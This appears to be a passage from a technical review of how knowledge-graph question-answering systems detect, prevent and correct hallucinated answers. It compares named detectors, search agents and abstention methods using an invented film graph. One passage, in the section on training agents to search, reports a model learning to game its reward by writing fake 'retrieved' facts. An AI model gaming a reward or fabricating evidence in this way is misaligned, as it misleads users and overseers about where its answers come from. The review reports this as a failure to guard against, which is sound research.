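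On WebQSP, the judge scored 30 points higher on G-Retriever's answers than on KAPING's when given the same information, although the share of hallucinated answers was similar. Sawczyn and colleagues do not explain the difference. G-Retriever may make cruder mistakes. Or it may have learned in training to return the kinds of answer that the gold lists contain, so fewer of its "hallucinations" are correct answers missing from the lists. Checking a sample of both systems' answers by hand would help decide between these explanations.

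In all these tests, Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new KG-Guard for each combination of answering model, retrieval method and system. They did not test whether a detector trained on one combination works on another. A developer who changes the language model may therefore need thousands of new labelled answers.

KG-Guard performs less well when trained on gold answers alone. The researchers trained another version to recognise correct nodes from the datasets' gold lists, without any answers from the language model, and used it to flag everything else. With the same number of training examples, F1 fell from 82.0 to 81.4 on WebQSP, from 87.4 to 81.7 on CWQ and from 84.3 to 71.3 on PUGG. KG-Guard evidently benefits from training on the mistakes that a particular language model makes.

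Sawczyn and colleagues did not test KG-Guard on MetaQA, whose three-hop questions would be a useful challenge because two rounds of message passing cannot carry the topic mark to an answer three hops away. Connecting the question node to every node would at least bring the question closer to the answer. That change raised F1 by 1.0 point on CWQ, which has some long chains, but lowered it by 0.6 points on WebQSP. MetaQA's known paths would also allow a direct test of whether the detector catches answers with the wrong final relation.

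### Whether KG-Guard was the first

Li and colleagues published GGA in December 2025, so Sawczyn and colleagues are wrong to say that nobody had studied this problem before KG-Guard. They also call KG-Guard, to their knowledge, the first dedicated method for it. GGA labels whole replies and needs both the model's internals and the gold path, so KG-Guard may still be the first detector to score each answer node without access to the model.

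Zhu and colleagues also claim that LUCID, their detector from June 2026, is the first. LUCID also uses a graph neural network, but its features include the answering model's attention to each node and relation, so it does not work with closed models. They trained it on one system's responses to CWQ questions, then tested it on three other datasets with three systems. AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across the nine tests. A graph-based detector can therefore work on new questions and retrieval systems, which makes KG-Guard's lack of a transfer test a notable gap.

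Their hand-labelled responses also provide a second test of SelfCheckGPT. The version that looks for contradictions between samples had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.81, including about 0.70 on WebQSP, much better than its near-chance result on KG-Guard's WebQSP data. This second test scored whole responses, while KG-Guard's scored single names, so SelfCheckGPT's poor result against KG-Guard may partly reflect how the KG-Guard researchers adapted it.

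### The other MetaQA

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector also called MetaQA, which is unrelated to the film benchmark. The researchers did not use the film questions or give the model a knowledge graph.

The detector is meant to catch errors that a model repeats, which SelfCheckGPT misses. It borrows metamorphic testing from software engineering, where testers who don't know the right output check whether outputs change as they should when the input changes. The model gives a short answer, then rewrites it as several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning. In separate prompts, the same model checks whether each statement is true. If the answer is right, the model should accept the statements that match it and reject the opposite ones.

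Each response that breaks this pattern scores 1, each that fits scores 0, and "not sure" scores 0.5. The average is the hallucination score. For the answer "Tom Reyes acted in *Night Ferry*", the check might go like this:

| Statement | Expected if the answer is right | Model's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Reyes was in the cast of *Night Ferry* | Yes | No | 1 |
| *Night Ferry* featured Tom Reyes as an actor | Yes | Yes | 0 |
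| Tom Reyes did not act in *Night Ferry* | No | Yes | 1 |
| *Night Ferry* had no role for Tom Reyes | No | Not sure | 0.5 |

The average is 0.625, above the default cut-off of 0.5, so the detector flags the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on four models' answers to 1,582 general-knowledge questions. Its average F1 was 0.584 for GPT-4o, against 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT, and 0.435 for Mistral-7B, against 0.205. Across the four models, its lead over SelfCheckGPT ranged from 0.154 to 0.368. With GPT-4o, the detector used about 15 times as many tokens as answering the question alone, and SelfCheckGPT used about 18 times.

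The comparison may put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues report setting every model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1, whereas Manakul and colleagues drew their samples at 1.0. At 0.1 a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time, which leaves SelfCheckGPT few differences to detect. The metamorphic detector has a weakness too, because the opposite that the model writes for a claim is sometimes wrong. For the false claim that people use 10% of their brains, it wrote that 90% goes unused, which means the same thing.

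The ranking reversed on answers from knowledge graphs. The metamorphic detector had a lower AUC than the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT in all nine of Zhu and colleagues' tests, with scores from 0.50 to 0.66. Yang and colleagues' design prompts the model about what is true in general, without showing it the subgraph, so the model may reject a statement that the graph supports or accept one that it learned in training but that the graph lacks.

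Sok and colleagues' MetaRAG addresses this by checking the rewritten statements against the retrieved text. It splits a reply into single facts, scores each one, and gives the reply the score of its worst fact. The same procedure could use triples, but they tested it only on a company's internal documents, with 67 replies, of which 31 were hallucinated. The scoring is also awkward for incomplete graphs. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a fact, the right verdict on every variant is "not sure", which gives a score of exactly 0.5, the suggested cut-off. For example, the film graph neither confirms nor rules out the answer "Ana Brandt directed *Glass Harbour*", so it would score 0.5.

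## Reducing hallucinations while the answer is produced

A system can prevent some hallucinations by restricting how the language model produces its answer. The loosest method puts facts from the graph in the prompt and lets the model write anything. Stricter methods make the model search the graph step by step, plan a route for a program to follow, or write only paths that exist in the graph. In the strictest method, the model writes a query and the system returns whatever the database finds.

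Tighter control can rule out invented names and false links between entities, but the model may still pick the wrong relation and follow a real path to a wrong answer. Claims of "zero hallucination" leave out this kind of error. The largest recent gains have come from training small models to search the graph well.

The three-hop question "Who acted in the other films by the director of *The Salt Road*?" shows how the methods differ. In the invented film graph, the right answers are Iris Cole and Paul Wren.

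### Facts in the prompt

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) introduced KAPING, the system whose errors were later used to train KG-Guard. The original version uses top-k similarity search to select triples attached to the entities named in the question, then lists them above the question, so the model needs no training.

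The only actor in the triples attached to *The Salt Road* is Leo Marsh, who is a wrong answer. A larger neighbourhood would include the right names but might not fit in the prompt. Baek and colleagues report that 27% of WebQSP questions already name entities with more than 1,000 triples.

Baek and colleagues also tried adding random triples about the named entities. In one of their tests, this raised the accuracy of T5, with 0.8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 21.6%. The accuracy of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, rose only from 63.6% to 65.9%. Some random triples contain the answer by chance, and others may show a weak model what kind of answer to give. A gain over the model alone therefore does not prove that a system found the right facts.

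Putting too many facts in the prompt can make answers worse. He, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B on WebQSP, whose questions each come with a graph averaging about 1,371 nodes and 4,252 edges. The model scored 61.2% with the question alone and 41.1% when the prompt also contained the graph as text. Their method, *G-Retriever*, removes about 99% of the nodes and scored 70.5%. It picks a connected subgraph with the Steiner tree method, then gives the model both the subgraph's text and a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that a trained graph network computes from the subgraph. Training explains part of the gain, but a trained soft prompt without retrieval scored only 48.3%.

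He and colleagues measured hallucination directly by asking for answers along with the supporting nodes and edges, then checking 100 responses by hand. The graphs in this test described images, so a typical question was which animal was in the bushes. The baseline received the graph only as a soft prompt, with no text.

| | Soft prompt only | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Cited nodes that exist | 31% | 77% |
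| Cited edges that exist | 12% | 76% |
| Responses citing only real nodes and edges | 8% | 62% |

The baseline had to recover names from vectors, so much of the improvement may come from giving the model readable text. G-Retriever still cited something not in the graph in 38% of its responses. The check did not test whether the cited edges supported the answer.

For the film question, a good subgraph would contain both actors, but it might also contain Tom Reyes, who wrote *Night Ferry*. The model could still name him or invent a name. Li and colleagues found such errors even though every prompt contained the complete path to the answer. Putting facts in the prompt makes hallucinations less likely, but every kind of error remains possible.

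### Searching one step at a time

StructGPT lets the model see only a small part of the graph at a time. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *StructGPT*, gave ChatGPT two functions. One lists the relations attached to an entity, and the other returns the triples for the relations that the model selects. After each hop, the model decides whether it has enough information to answer. On the film question, a correct search would go like this:

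```
Relations of The Salt Road:  directed_by, starred_actors, release_year
Choose directed_by:          Ana Brandt
Relations of Ana Brandt:     directed_by (reversed)
Choose it:                   The Salt Road, Night Ferry
Relations of Night Ferry:    directed_by, starred_actors, written_by
Choose starred_actors:       Iris Cole, Paul Wren
```

The second function, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, follows triples only from subject to object, so a film graph needs reversed copies of its relations for the function to reach a film from its director.

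If the system returns only entities that the search reached, it cannot invent a name. The model can still give a wrong answer by choosing `written_by` at the last step, stopping at *Night Ferry*, or going back to *The Salt Road* and returning Leo Marsh. A mistake at one hop also carries over to the next, which may explain StructGPT's drop to 79.6% on MetaQA's three-hop questions. On WebQSP, StructGPT raised ChatGPT's hits@1 by 11.4 points compared with answering without the graph.

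Think-on-Graph keeps several partial paths and extends the most promising ones, so a single bad choice does less damage, but this takes a lot of computation and time. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured an average of 11.6 model calls, 7,069 input tokens and 16 seconds per WebQSP question for Think-on-Graph.

Its accuracy also depends heavily on the model. Its published scores with GPT-4 are about 82% on WebQSP and 69% on CWQ. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports that it scores 65.0% and 32.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

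More correct answers do not always mean far fewer hallucinations. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognition Inspired RAG with Knowledge Graph for Complex Problem Solving*, sorted answers to HotpotQA questions into three groups:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no graph | 19.1% | 25.7% | 55.2% |
| Think-on-Graph | 29.3% | 20.2% | 50.5% |

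Think-on-Graph raised the share of correct answers by 10.2 points but cut hallucinations by only 4.7 points, because it also abstained less. The split between correct, hallucinated and abstained answers is approximate, since the "correct" figures are identical to average word-overlap scores elsewhere in the paper. People wrote the questions about Wikipedia articles, but the system searched Wikidata, which may lack many of the facts needed to answer them.

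### Planning the route first

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) separates planning from searching. A trained model first writes a sequence of relations, and a program then finds every path in the graph that matches it. Finally, a model reads those paths and answers. This takes two model calls per question.

For the film question, the right plan is `directed_by`, then `directed_by` reversed, then `starred_actors`. The program would find three paths:

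```
The Salt Road → Ana Brandt → Night Ferry   → Iris Cole
The Salt Road → Ana Brandt → Night Ferry   → Paul Wren
The Salt Road → Ana Brandt → The Salt Road → Leo Marsh
```

All three exist, but the third doesn't account for the word "other", which a list of relations cannot express, so the answering model has to leave out Leo Marsh itself. Planning reduces omissions because the program finds both actors without the model having to search for each one. But if the plan ended in `written_by`, the program would just as reliably return Tom Reyes instead.

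A plan can also use relations that the graph does not contain. The program then finds nothing, and the model may answer from memory. RoG, with Llama-2-7B, found a right answer for 85.7% of WebQSP questions and 62.6% of CWQ questions, but its training questions came from those two datasets. On four other datasets, the KG-R1 paper measured an average of only 20.8% for RoG with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 18.8% for the same model without a graph. Two of the four use Freebase, as WebQSP does, so an unfamiliar graph cannot fully explain the drop.

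Planning works much better on MetaQA, where Shrestha and Kim's system reached 97.0% on three-hop questions with GPT-5-mini. But MetaQA has only nine relations, while the part of Freebase that Luo and colleagues used has 7,058.

### Allowing only paths that exist

Luo and colleagues' own method, Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR), controls the model as it writes each token. A program first collects every path within a set number of hops of the topic entity. It writes the paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree, which merges paths that begin the same way. Part of the tree for the film question would look like this:

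```
The Salt Road
├── directed_by
│   └── Ana Brandt
│       └── directed_by (reversed)
│           └── Night Ferry
│               ├── starred_actors
│               │   ├── Iris Cole
│               │   └── Paul Wren
│               └── written_by
│                   └── Tom Reyes
├── starred_actors
│   └── Leo Marsh
└── release_year
    └── 1994
```

A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability. GCR multiplies each probability by C, which is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 if it does not:

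```
P(path | question) = Π P(token | question, earlier tokens) × C(token | earlier tokens)
```

Once the model has written the path as far as `starred_actors` under *Night Ferry*, it can continue only with "Iris" or "Paul". It cannot write "Clara Dunn", no matter how likely its training makes that name. But it could have chosen `written_by` one step earlier.

GCR constrains the model only while it generates a path. The model produces ten paths with proposed answers, and it writes those answers without restriction. A second model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then uses the paths and answers to write the final answer, also without restriction. GCR therefore guarantees that the paths exist in the graph, but the final answer can still contain names that do not.

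Its default tree also covers only two hops, so it would stop at *Night Ferry* without reaching either actor. On WebQSP, whose questions are short, a deeper tree lowered accuracy by adding irrelevant paths. On CWQ, F1 was 62.4 for two-hop questions and 43.8 for those needing three or more.

### What "zero hallucination" means

Luo and colleagues report that GCR reasons with zero hallucination, by which they mean that every path the model generates exists in the graph. They checked the paths for the questions that GCR answered correctly, and all of them existed, as the constraint guarantees.

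On CWQ, removing the constraint barely changed the share of questions answered correctly, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a real path. On WebQSP, the constraint made answers both more accurate and easier to trace.

Precision, the share of returned names that appear in the gold list, is a stricter test. With ChatGPT as the second model, GCR's precision averaged 80.0% on WebQSP and 61.1% on CWQ. Faulty gold lists explain some of the mismatches, but Luo and colleagues also describe clear errors. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a real path from a government position she held to its jurisdiction and answered "Queensland". The right answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

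A correct answer can rest on a path that does not support it. For the question about Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR went from Ferguson to his child Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, and Luo and colleagues present this as faithful reasoning. But the path shows only that they have a child together, and the same reasoning would give a wrong answer for an unmarried couple.

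The constraint also does little for a model that has not learned to choose among paths. On WebQSP, Llama-3.1-8B with the prefix tree led to a right answer for only 28.3% of questions before training on paths from questions to answers, and for 92.7% after. A trained model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 87.5%.

GCR is efficient, using two model calls, 231 input tokens and 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question. But it needs control over the model's choice of tokens, which many commercial services do not offer. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the paths with an open model and using a commercial one only for the final answer.

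### Writing a query

A formal query can express conditions that a path cannot, such as excluding the starting film. Small changes to the SPARQL query for the film question produce different results:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct query | Iris Cole, Paul Wren |
| `written_by` replaces `starred_actors` | Tom Reyes |
| No condition excluding *The Salt Road* | Iris Cole, Paul Wren, Leo Marsh |
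| A relation that is not in the graph | Nothing |

If the system returns the database's result directly, it cannot invent a name, misread a triple or overlook one of the matches, so all remaining errors come from the query or the graph. This explains how Madani and colleagues' logic programs could answer every MetaQA question correctly, since these questions about films require only a few kinds of query.

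Larger graphs make it harder to write the right query on the first attempt. *Learning to Refine* (2025) trains a model to write a SPARQL query, look at the result and revise the query if necessary. The model learns from whether the final answer is correct, without examples of each step. An empty result is a clear sign that something is wrong, but the second and third queries in the table give no such sign because they return plausible names. The model also writes the final answer after seeing the results, so it could still add a name that the database did not return.

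### Training agents to search

*Learning to Refine* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step search.

KG-R1, from September 2025, trains Qwen2.5-3B to call four simple functions that move forwards or backwards along the graph's relations. The model can take up to five turns and earns rewards for valid calls, for retrieving a gold answer and for giving a correct one. It scored 82.8% on WebQSP and 65.3% on CWQ. ReKnoS, a step-by-step method without this training, scored slightly higher, at 84.7% and 65.6%, but used Qwen3-235B, a model almost 80 times larger. KG-R1 processes about 3,200 tokens per question, fewer than half as many as Think-on-Graph, and takes 6.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip.

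Not all of KG-R1's correct answers came from the graph. It retrieved a gold answer for 77.5% of WebQSP questions and 52.1% of CWQ questions, both below its accuracy. On CWQ, the difference is 13.2 points, or about a fifth of the questions it got right. Some may be mismatches between names, but the model probably supplied many of the answers from memory. Answers from memory would count as hallucinations here, although the benchmark scores them as correct. The difference grew to 17.6 points when the researchers removed the reward for retrieving a gold answer.

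Rewards can also teach a model to fabricate evidence. KG-R1 reports that a model trained with PPO, an older training algorithm, learned to earn rewards by writing fake "retrieved" facts in the expected format. Its accuracy on CWQ was only 35.7%. A system can guard against this by keeping its own record of what the graph returned and ignoring any results that the model writes.

*GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) achieved higher scores by teaching the model to search before reinforcement learning began. The researchers generated 15,000 example searches from random walks through Freebase, then added 6,000 searches by GPT-4o-mini, including some that recovered from mistakes. They kept a GPT-4o-mini search only if its answer was correct and every name it returned appeared in the retrieved facts, which excluded lucky answers from memory. The final reinforcement learning stage rewarded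 only correct answers, without checking whether the names appeared in the retrieved facts.

The table compares the main trained systems. "Any" is the share of questions with a right answer under each paper's lenient rule, and F1 also penalises wrong and missing names. Xu and colleagues call their version of "Any" exact match, but it cannot require the whole set of answers to match, because its average is higher than the average F1.

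| System | Models | WebQSP, any | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, any | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GCR | Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |
| KG-R1, retested by Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| GraphWalker | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5 | 88.6 | 79.6 | 74.2 |

GCR and GraphWalker score about the same on WebQSP by the lenient measure, but GraphWalker's F1 is 14.5 points higher, evidently because it returns more complete lists, fewer wrong names, or both. GraphWalker was trained only on CWQ, so Xu and colleagues describe its WebQSP score as evidence that its skills transfer. That evidence is limited because CWQ's questions are expanded versions of WebQSP's. A better test is the part of GrailQA, another Freebase dataset, that Xu and colleagues reserve for unfamiliar questions, where GraphWalker's F1 was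 84.4.

GraphWalker received the correct topic entities, which removes one source of error. It needs more computation than GCR, taking up to ten turns per question and using a second language model to rank the relations at each step. Reinforcement learning made its searches longer, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to gathering and checking more evidence.

*KG-Hopper* (2026) rewards every call to the graph but lets the model use its own knowledge when the graph lacks a fact. When no gold answer is available, a larger language model judges the reply from its own knowledge, so *KG-Hopper* can reward answers that the graph does not support.

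*RANGER* (2026) addresses paths that exist in the graph but answer the wrong question. It makes training questions by hiding a triple, such as the one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and asks the agent to reach Paris by another route. A language model scores how well the route fits the question, so that the agent does not learn only to reach the right place. The training depends on the quality of those scores. If the model accepted the route through Ferguson's child, the agent would learn to make the same mistake.

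### How much the graph adds

Xu and colleagues also tested untrained models with GraphWalker's search tools, using the same lenient measure:

| Model | WebQSP, no graph | WebQSP, with graph | CWQ, no graph | CWQ, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.9 | 68.4 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 | 79.6 | 45.5 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 76.7 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as GraphWalker | – | 91.5 | – | 79.6 |

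Access to the graph helped every model, but Qwen2.5-7B gained more from training than from graph access alone. After training, it outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on both datasets. Some of that lead may come from learning what the gold lists usually contain, which the untrained models could not learn.

The size of the gain also depends on how researchers test the model without a graph. Xu and colleagues report 50.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on WebQSP, while the KG-R1 paper reports 21.4% for the same model. The two papers used different prompts and scoring rules. Comparing one paper's system with another's baseline could make the graph look far more or less useful than it is.

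DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model in the table, is well behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models have memorized more of the answers to these public datasets. El Khatib and Difallah found that GPT-5.5 answered 74.0% of CWQ questions without a graph, close to GraphWalker's 79.6% with one. The scoring may differ, but a small lead on CWQ is no longer good evidence that a system relies on its graph.

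Specialised graphs provide a better test because models remember less of their content. Cheng and colleagues used questions about graphs of online shopping, books, academic papers and healthcare. Without the graph, Llama-2-13B matched the gold answer for 3% to 7% of the questions in each area. Graph-CoT, which searches step by step, reached 15% to 25%. Their own system, which splits a question into simpler ones before searching, reached 22% to 30%.

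## Correcting or withholding an answer after it is produced

After a model produces an answer, a system can ask it to try again, revise the text against the graph, or withhold whatever looks doubtful. In the most relevant test, asking the model again after KG-Guard had flagged suspect names raised F1 by 13 to 14.5 points, but much of that gain may come from the model replying "unknown" more often. Withholding doubtful answers makes the remaining ones more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered.

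### Flagging names and asking again

Sawczyn and colleagues put KG-Guard, their classifier of answer nodes, into a correction loop. Suppose a model answers "Who acted in *Night Ferry*?" with Iris Cole, who did, and Tom Reyes, who only wrote the film. KG-Guard flags Tom Reyes. The loop then sends the model the question and subgraph again, along with its last answer and a message listing the flagged name. If the model now answers Iris Cole and Paul Wren, and KG-Guard flags neither, the loop stops. Otherwise it continues for up to five rounds.

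With Llama-4-Scout as the answering model, scores rose on all three datasets:

| | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| CWQ | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, so a developer could stop there to save computation. A substantial share of questions still had a flagged name after five rounds.

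Sawczyn and colleagues call a question "resolved" once KG-Guard flags nothing, but the answer may still be wrong. KG-Guard missed about 19% of the hallucinated names on WebQSP in the detection tests. It also flagged about 60% of the correct names on PUGG, so the loop must often report correct answers to the model as suspect. A reply of "unknown" contains no name to flag, so it always ends the loop.

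### Where the gain comes from

The loop uses the same subgraph in every round, so it cannot recover an answer that retrieval missed. The exact match of 68.8% on CWQ is therefore puzzling, because the model could name only nodes in the subgraph, and only 39.9% of the test questions had a gold answer there. Leaving out the questions on which the model first abstained raises the highest possible score only to about 57%. PUGG has the same problem, with an exact match of 62.3% when the highest possible score is 47.7% on all questions and about 60% without those abstentions.

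The scores must therefore give credit for some abstentions or leave them out. Sawczyn and colleagues do not say how they score an answer of "unknown". One rule that would fit the numbers gives full marks for abstaining when the subgraph contains no gold answer. Under that rule, abstentions would supply about 33 of the 51.1 points the model scored on CWQ before any correction.

Under the same rule, the gain could come entirely from abstention. On about 27% of all CWQ questions, the model at first returned names although the subgraph held no gold answer. Changing two thirds of those replies to "unknown" would produce the whole 17.6-point rise in exact match without any new correct names. Explaining the full gain this way would require changing nearly four fifths of such replies on WebQSP and just over half on PUGG. The loop would still prevent hallucinations, but more by making the model abstain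 than by correcting its answers. A count of the answers that went from wrong to right, from wrong to "unknown" and from right to wrong would show whether this happened.

The paper also has no control, in the main text or the appendix, that asks the model again without flags or with randomly chosen ones. A second attempt may help by itself, and any hint of an error may make a model more cautious. If random flags produced the same gain, KG-Guard's detection would be contributing nothing. Its detection scores make that unlikely on WebQSP, but how much of the 13-point gain depends on detection is unknown.

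### Checking a draft against the graph

An older approach, retrofitting, starts from an answer the model wrote from memory. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KGR, in which a language model splits the draft into separate claims, picks out the entities in them, selects relevant triples from Wikidata, compares each claim with those triples, and rewrites the draft.

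One question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. In ChatGPT's draft, he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. In the first round, KGR found a triple giving Rome as the place of death and corrected the city, but the draft still named the wrong region. In the second round, KGR looked up Rome and changed the region to Lazio. A search that started only from the entities in the question might have missed the triple linking Rome to Lazio, because the question doesn't mention Rome.

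Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three datasets. These are the exact-match scores with ChatGPT:

| | SimpleQuestions | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| Triples found from the question | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

On SimpleQuestions, whose questions take one hop, nearly all the gain came from simply having the triples. KGR beat ordinary retrieval by four points, or two questions, but with text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, ordinary retrieval was two points ahead. The evidence for checking the draft is stronger on the harder datasets, though the samples are too small to measure the advantage well.

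Most of KGR's failures came from picking the wrong entities or triples. On Mintaka, the model found 60% of the entities it needed, and only 45% of the entities it picked were relevant. KGR fixed most of the errors it could in the first round. Later rounds did not make its answers worse, whereas those of CRITIC, a similar method that checks drafts against web searches, tended to get worse because its searches returned different evidence each time.

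KGR can also keep a claim the model made from memory when the graph has no triple about it. Guan and colleagues count this as a strength on HotpotQA, where relevant triples are hard to find, but such a claim still counts as a hallucination in this report. *Position* (2026), a paper on what graphs can do for language models, groups KGR with the similar systems Re-KGR and TrustfulLLM. KG-Guard's loop belongs to the same family but uses a trained classifier instead of looking up triples.

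### Choosing when to answer

The alternative to fixing a doubtful answer is to withhold it. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, also counts partial forms, such as a model that says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A system that needs a firm rule can set a threshold on a detector's score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the result with two quantities, coverage and selective risk:

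```
coverage       = questions answered / all questions
selective risk = wrong answers given / questions answered
```

Suppose that a detector gives ten answers these hallucination scores:

```
Right:  0.05  0.10  0.20  0.35  0.45  0.65
Wrong:  0.30  0.55  0.80  0.90
```

The system answers only when the score is below the threshold. In the last two columns, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one or three.

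| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Right | Wrong | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 6 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 25% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 17% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If a wrong answer does little harm, the middle thresholds are best. If it does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the strictest threshold is best, although it discards half the right answers. Developers need to choose the threshold using separate questions, because one tuned to these ten may not suit others.

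KG-Guard's published detection results show roughly what would happen if a system simply deleted every flagged name and never asked again:

| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names before | 49% | 72% | 72% |
| Names kept | 54% | 26% | 16% |
| Wrong names among those kept | 17% | 27% | 29% |

These are estimates from its precision, recall and accuracy at the default threshold. Deletion needs no further model calls, so it is the natural baseline for the correction loop, but Sawczyn and colleagues do not report results for it. KG-Guard's scores are fairly well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2 to 8 percentage points, so a developer could roughly predict the effect of moving the threshold.

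A detector does not always need labelled answers. In *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, Goswami (2026) adds up the weights of the links between the evidence a system selected and the candidates it left out. On a set of multi-hop memory questions, ranking answers by this sum gave an area under the precision–coverage curve of 0.785, compared with 0.736 for the best retrieval score and 0.814 for a trained selector. On other benchmarks, the benefit varied with how the graph was built.

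### Abstention measured on graph questions

Without intervention, models abstain too rarely when evidence is missing. On CWQ, Llama-4-Scout guessed on nearly half the questions with no gold answer in the subgraph, and it abstained on 11.2% of those that had one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises similar findings for text, where large models tend to answer wrongly when the context is insufficient and small ones may abstain or err even when it is sufficient.

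*R2-KG* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds abstention into the search. A cheaper model, the Operator, explores the graph and collects triples, and a stronger one, the Supervisor, either answers from them or asks for more. If the Supervisor has not answered after 15 steps, the system abstains.

On 1,000 three-hop MetaQA questions, with GPT-4o as Supervisor and six different Operators, coverage ranged from 75.0% to 98.3%. When the system answered, it gave at least one gold answer 97.9% to 100% of the time. A weaker Operator therefore mostly reduced coverage and had little effect on accuracy. Raising the step limit from 5 to 15 increased coverage and slightly lowered accuracy, because a short limit lets the system finish only the easier questions.

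Since MetaQA's graph is complete, each of these abstentions misses an answer that the graph contains. Jo and colleagues trace abstentions to Operators that repeated the same call, did not follow the Supervisor's advice or wrote calls in the wrong format, and to Supervisors that misread large sets of triples. In one WebQSP case, the Operator had found Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf as the developers of TCP. The Supervisor requested proof that they had also developed the TCP/IP model, and the Operator then wrote malformed calls until it reached the limit.

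The team also tried a stricter version that makes three attempts with different prompts and keeps only what all three agree on. With GPT-4o mini as Operator, the published rates give these shares of all questions, where "right" means at least one gold answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, one attempt | 71.9% | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| WebQSP, three attempts | 64.8% | 4.4% | 30.8% |
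| MetaQA three-hop, one attempt | 94.5% | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| MetaQA three-hop, three attempts | 89.2% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

On WebQSP, the stricter rule removed five wrong answers per 100 questions but lost seven right ones, which is worthwhile wherever errors do serious harm. On MetaQA, there were almost no wrong answers to remove, and the rule still lost five right answers per 100 questions.

Ren and colleagues' system does the final lookup without the language model and abstains whenever the required fact is absent from its data structure, so it needs no threshold. This handles missing facts well, but if the question is misread, the system can still return a stored fact that answers a different question.

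### Answer sets with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, apply it to paths through a graph. A trained network scores each path, with lower scores for better paths. For every question in a held-out calibration set, the method records the best score of any path that ends at a gold answer. Nine questions might give

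```
0.1  0.2  0.2  0.3  0.4  0.5  0.6  0.8  ∞
```

where ∞ means that retrieval found no such path. To allow failure on 30% of questions, the method takes the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.7 = 7, which is 0.6, and returns the end point of every path that scores 0.6 or less. A new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any rank among the ten, so there is at least a 70% chance that its best correct path falls within the threshold.

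The method guarantees that the set contains at least one right answer. Suppose the paths for the three-hop film question score 0.3 for Iris Cole, 0.4 for Paul Wren, 0.5 for Tom Reyes and 0.7 for Leo Marsh. The method returns the first three names, even though Tom Reyes is a hallucinated answer.

In practice the sets are large:

| Allowed failure rate | WebQSP, sets with a right answer | Names per set | CWQ, sets with a right answer | Names per set |
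|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.8% | 17.8 | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| 50% | 61.4% | 7.1 | 58.8% | 11.4 |
| 80% | 50.8% | 1.6 | 29.9% | 3.4 |

CWQ has an average of 1.9 gold answers per question, so at least 92% of the names in the 24-name sets must be wrong. Lin and colleagues did not test failure rates below 30%. Much lower rates may be impossible to achieve, because no threshold can recover a path that retrieval missed. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only while new questions resemble the calibration set.

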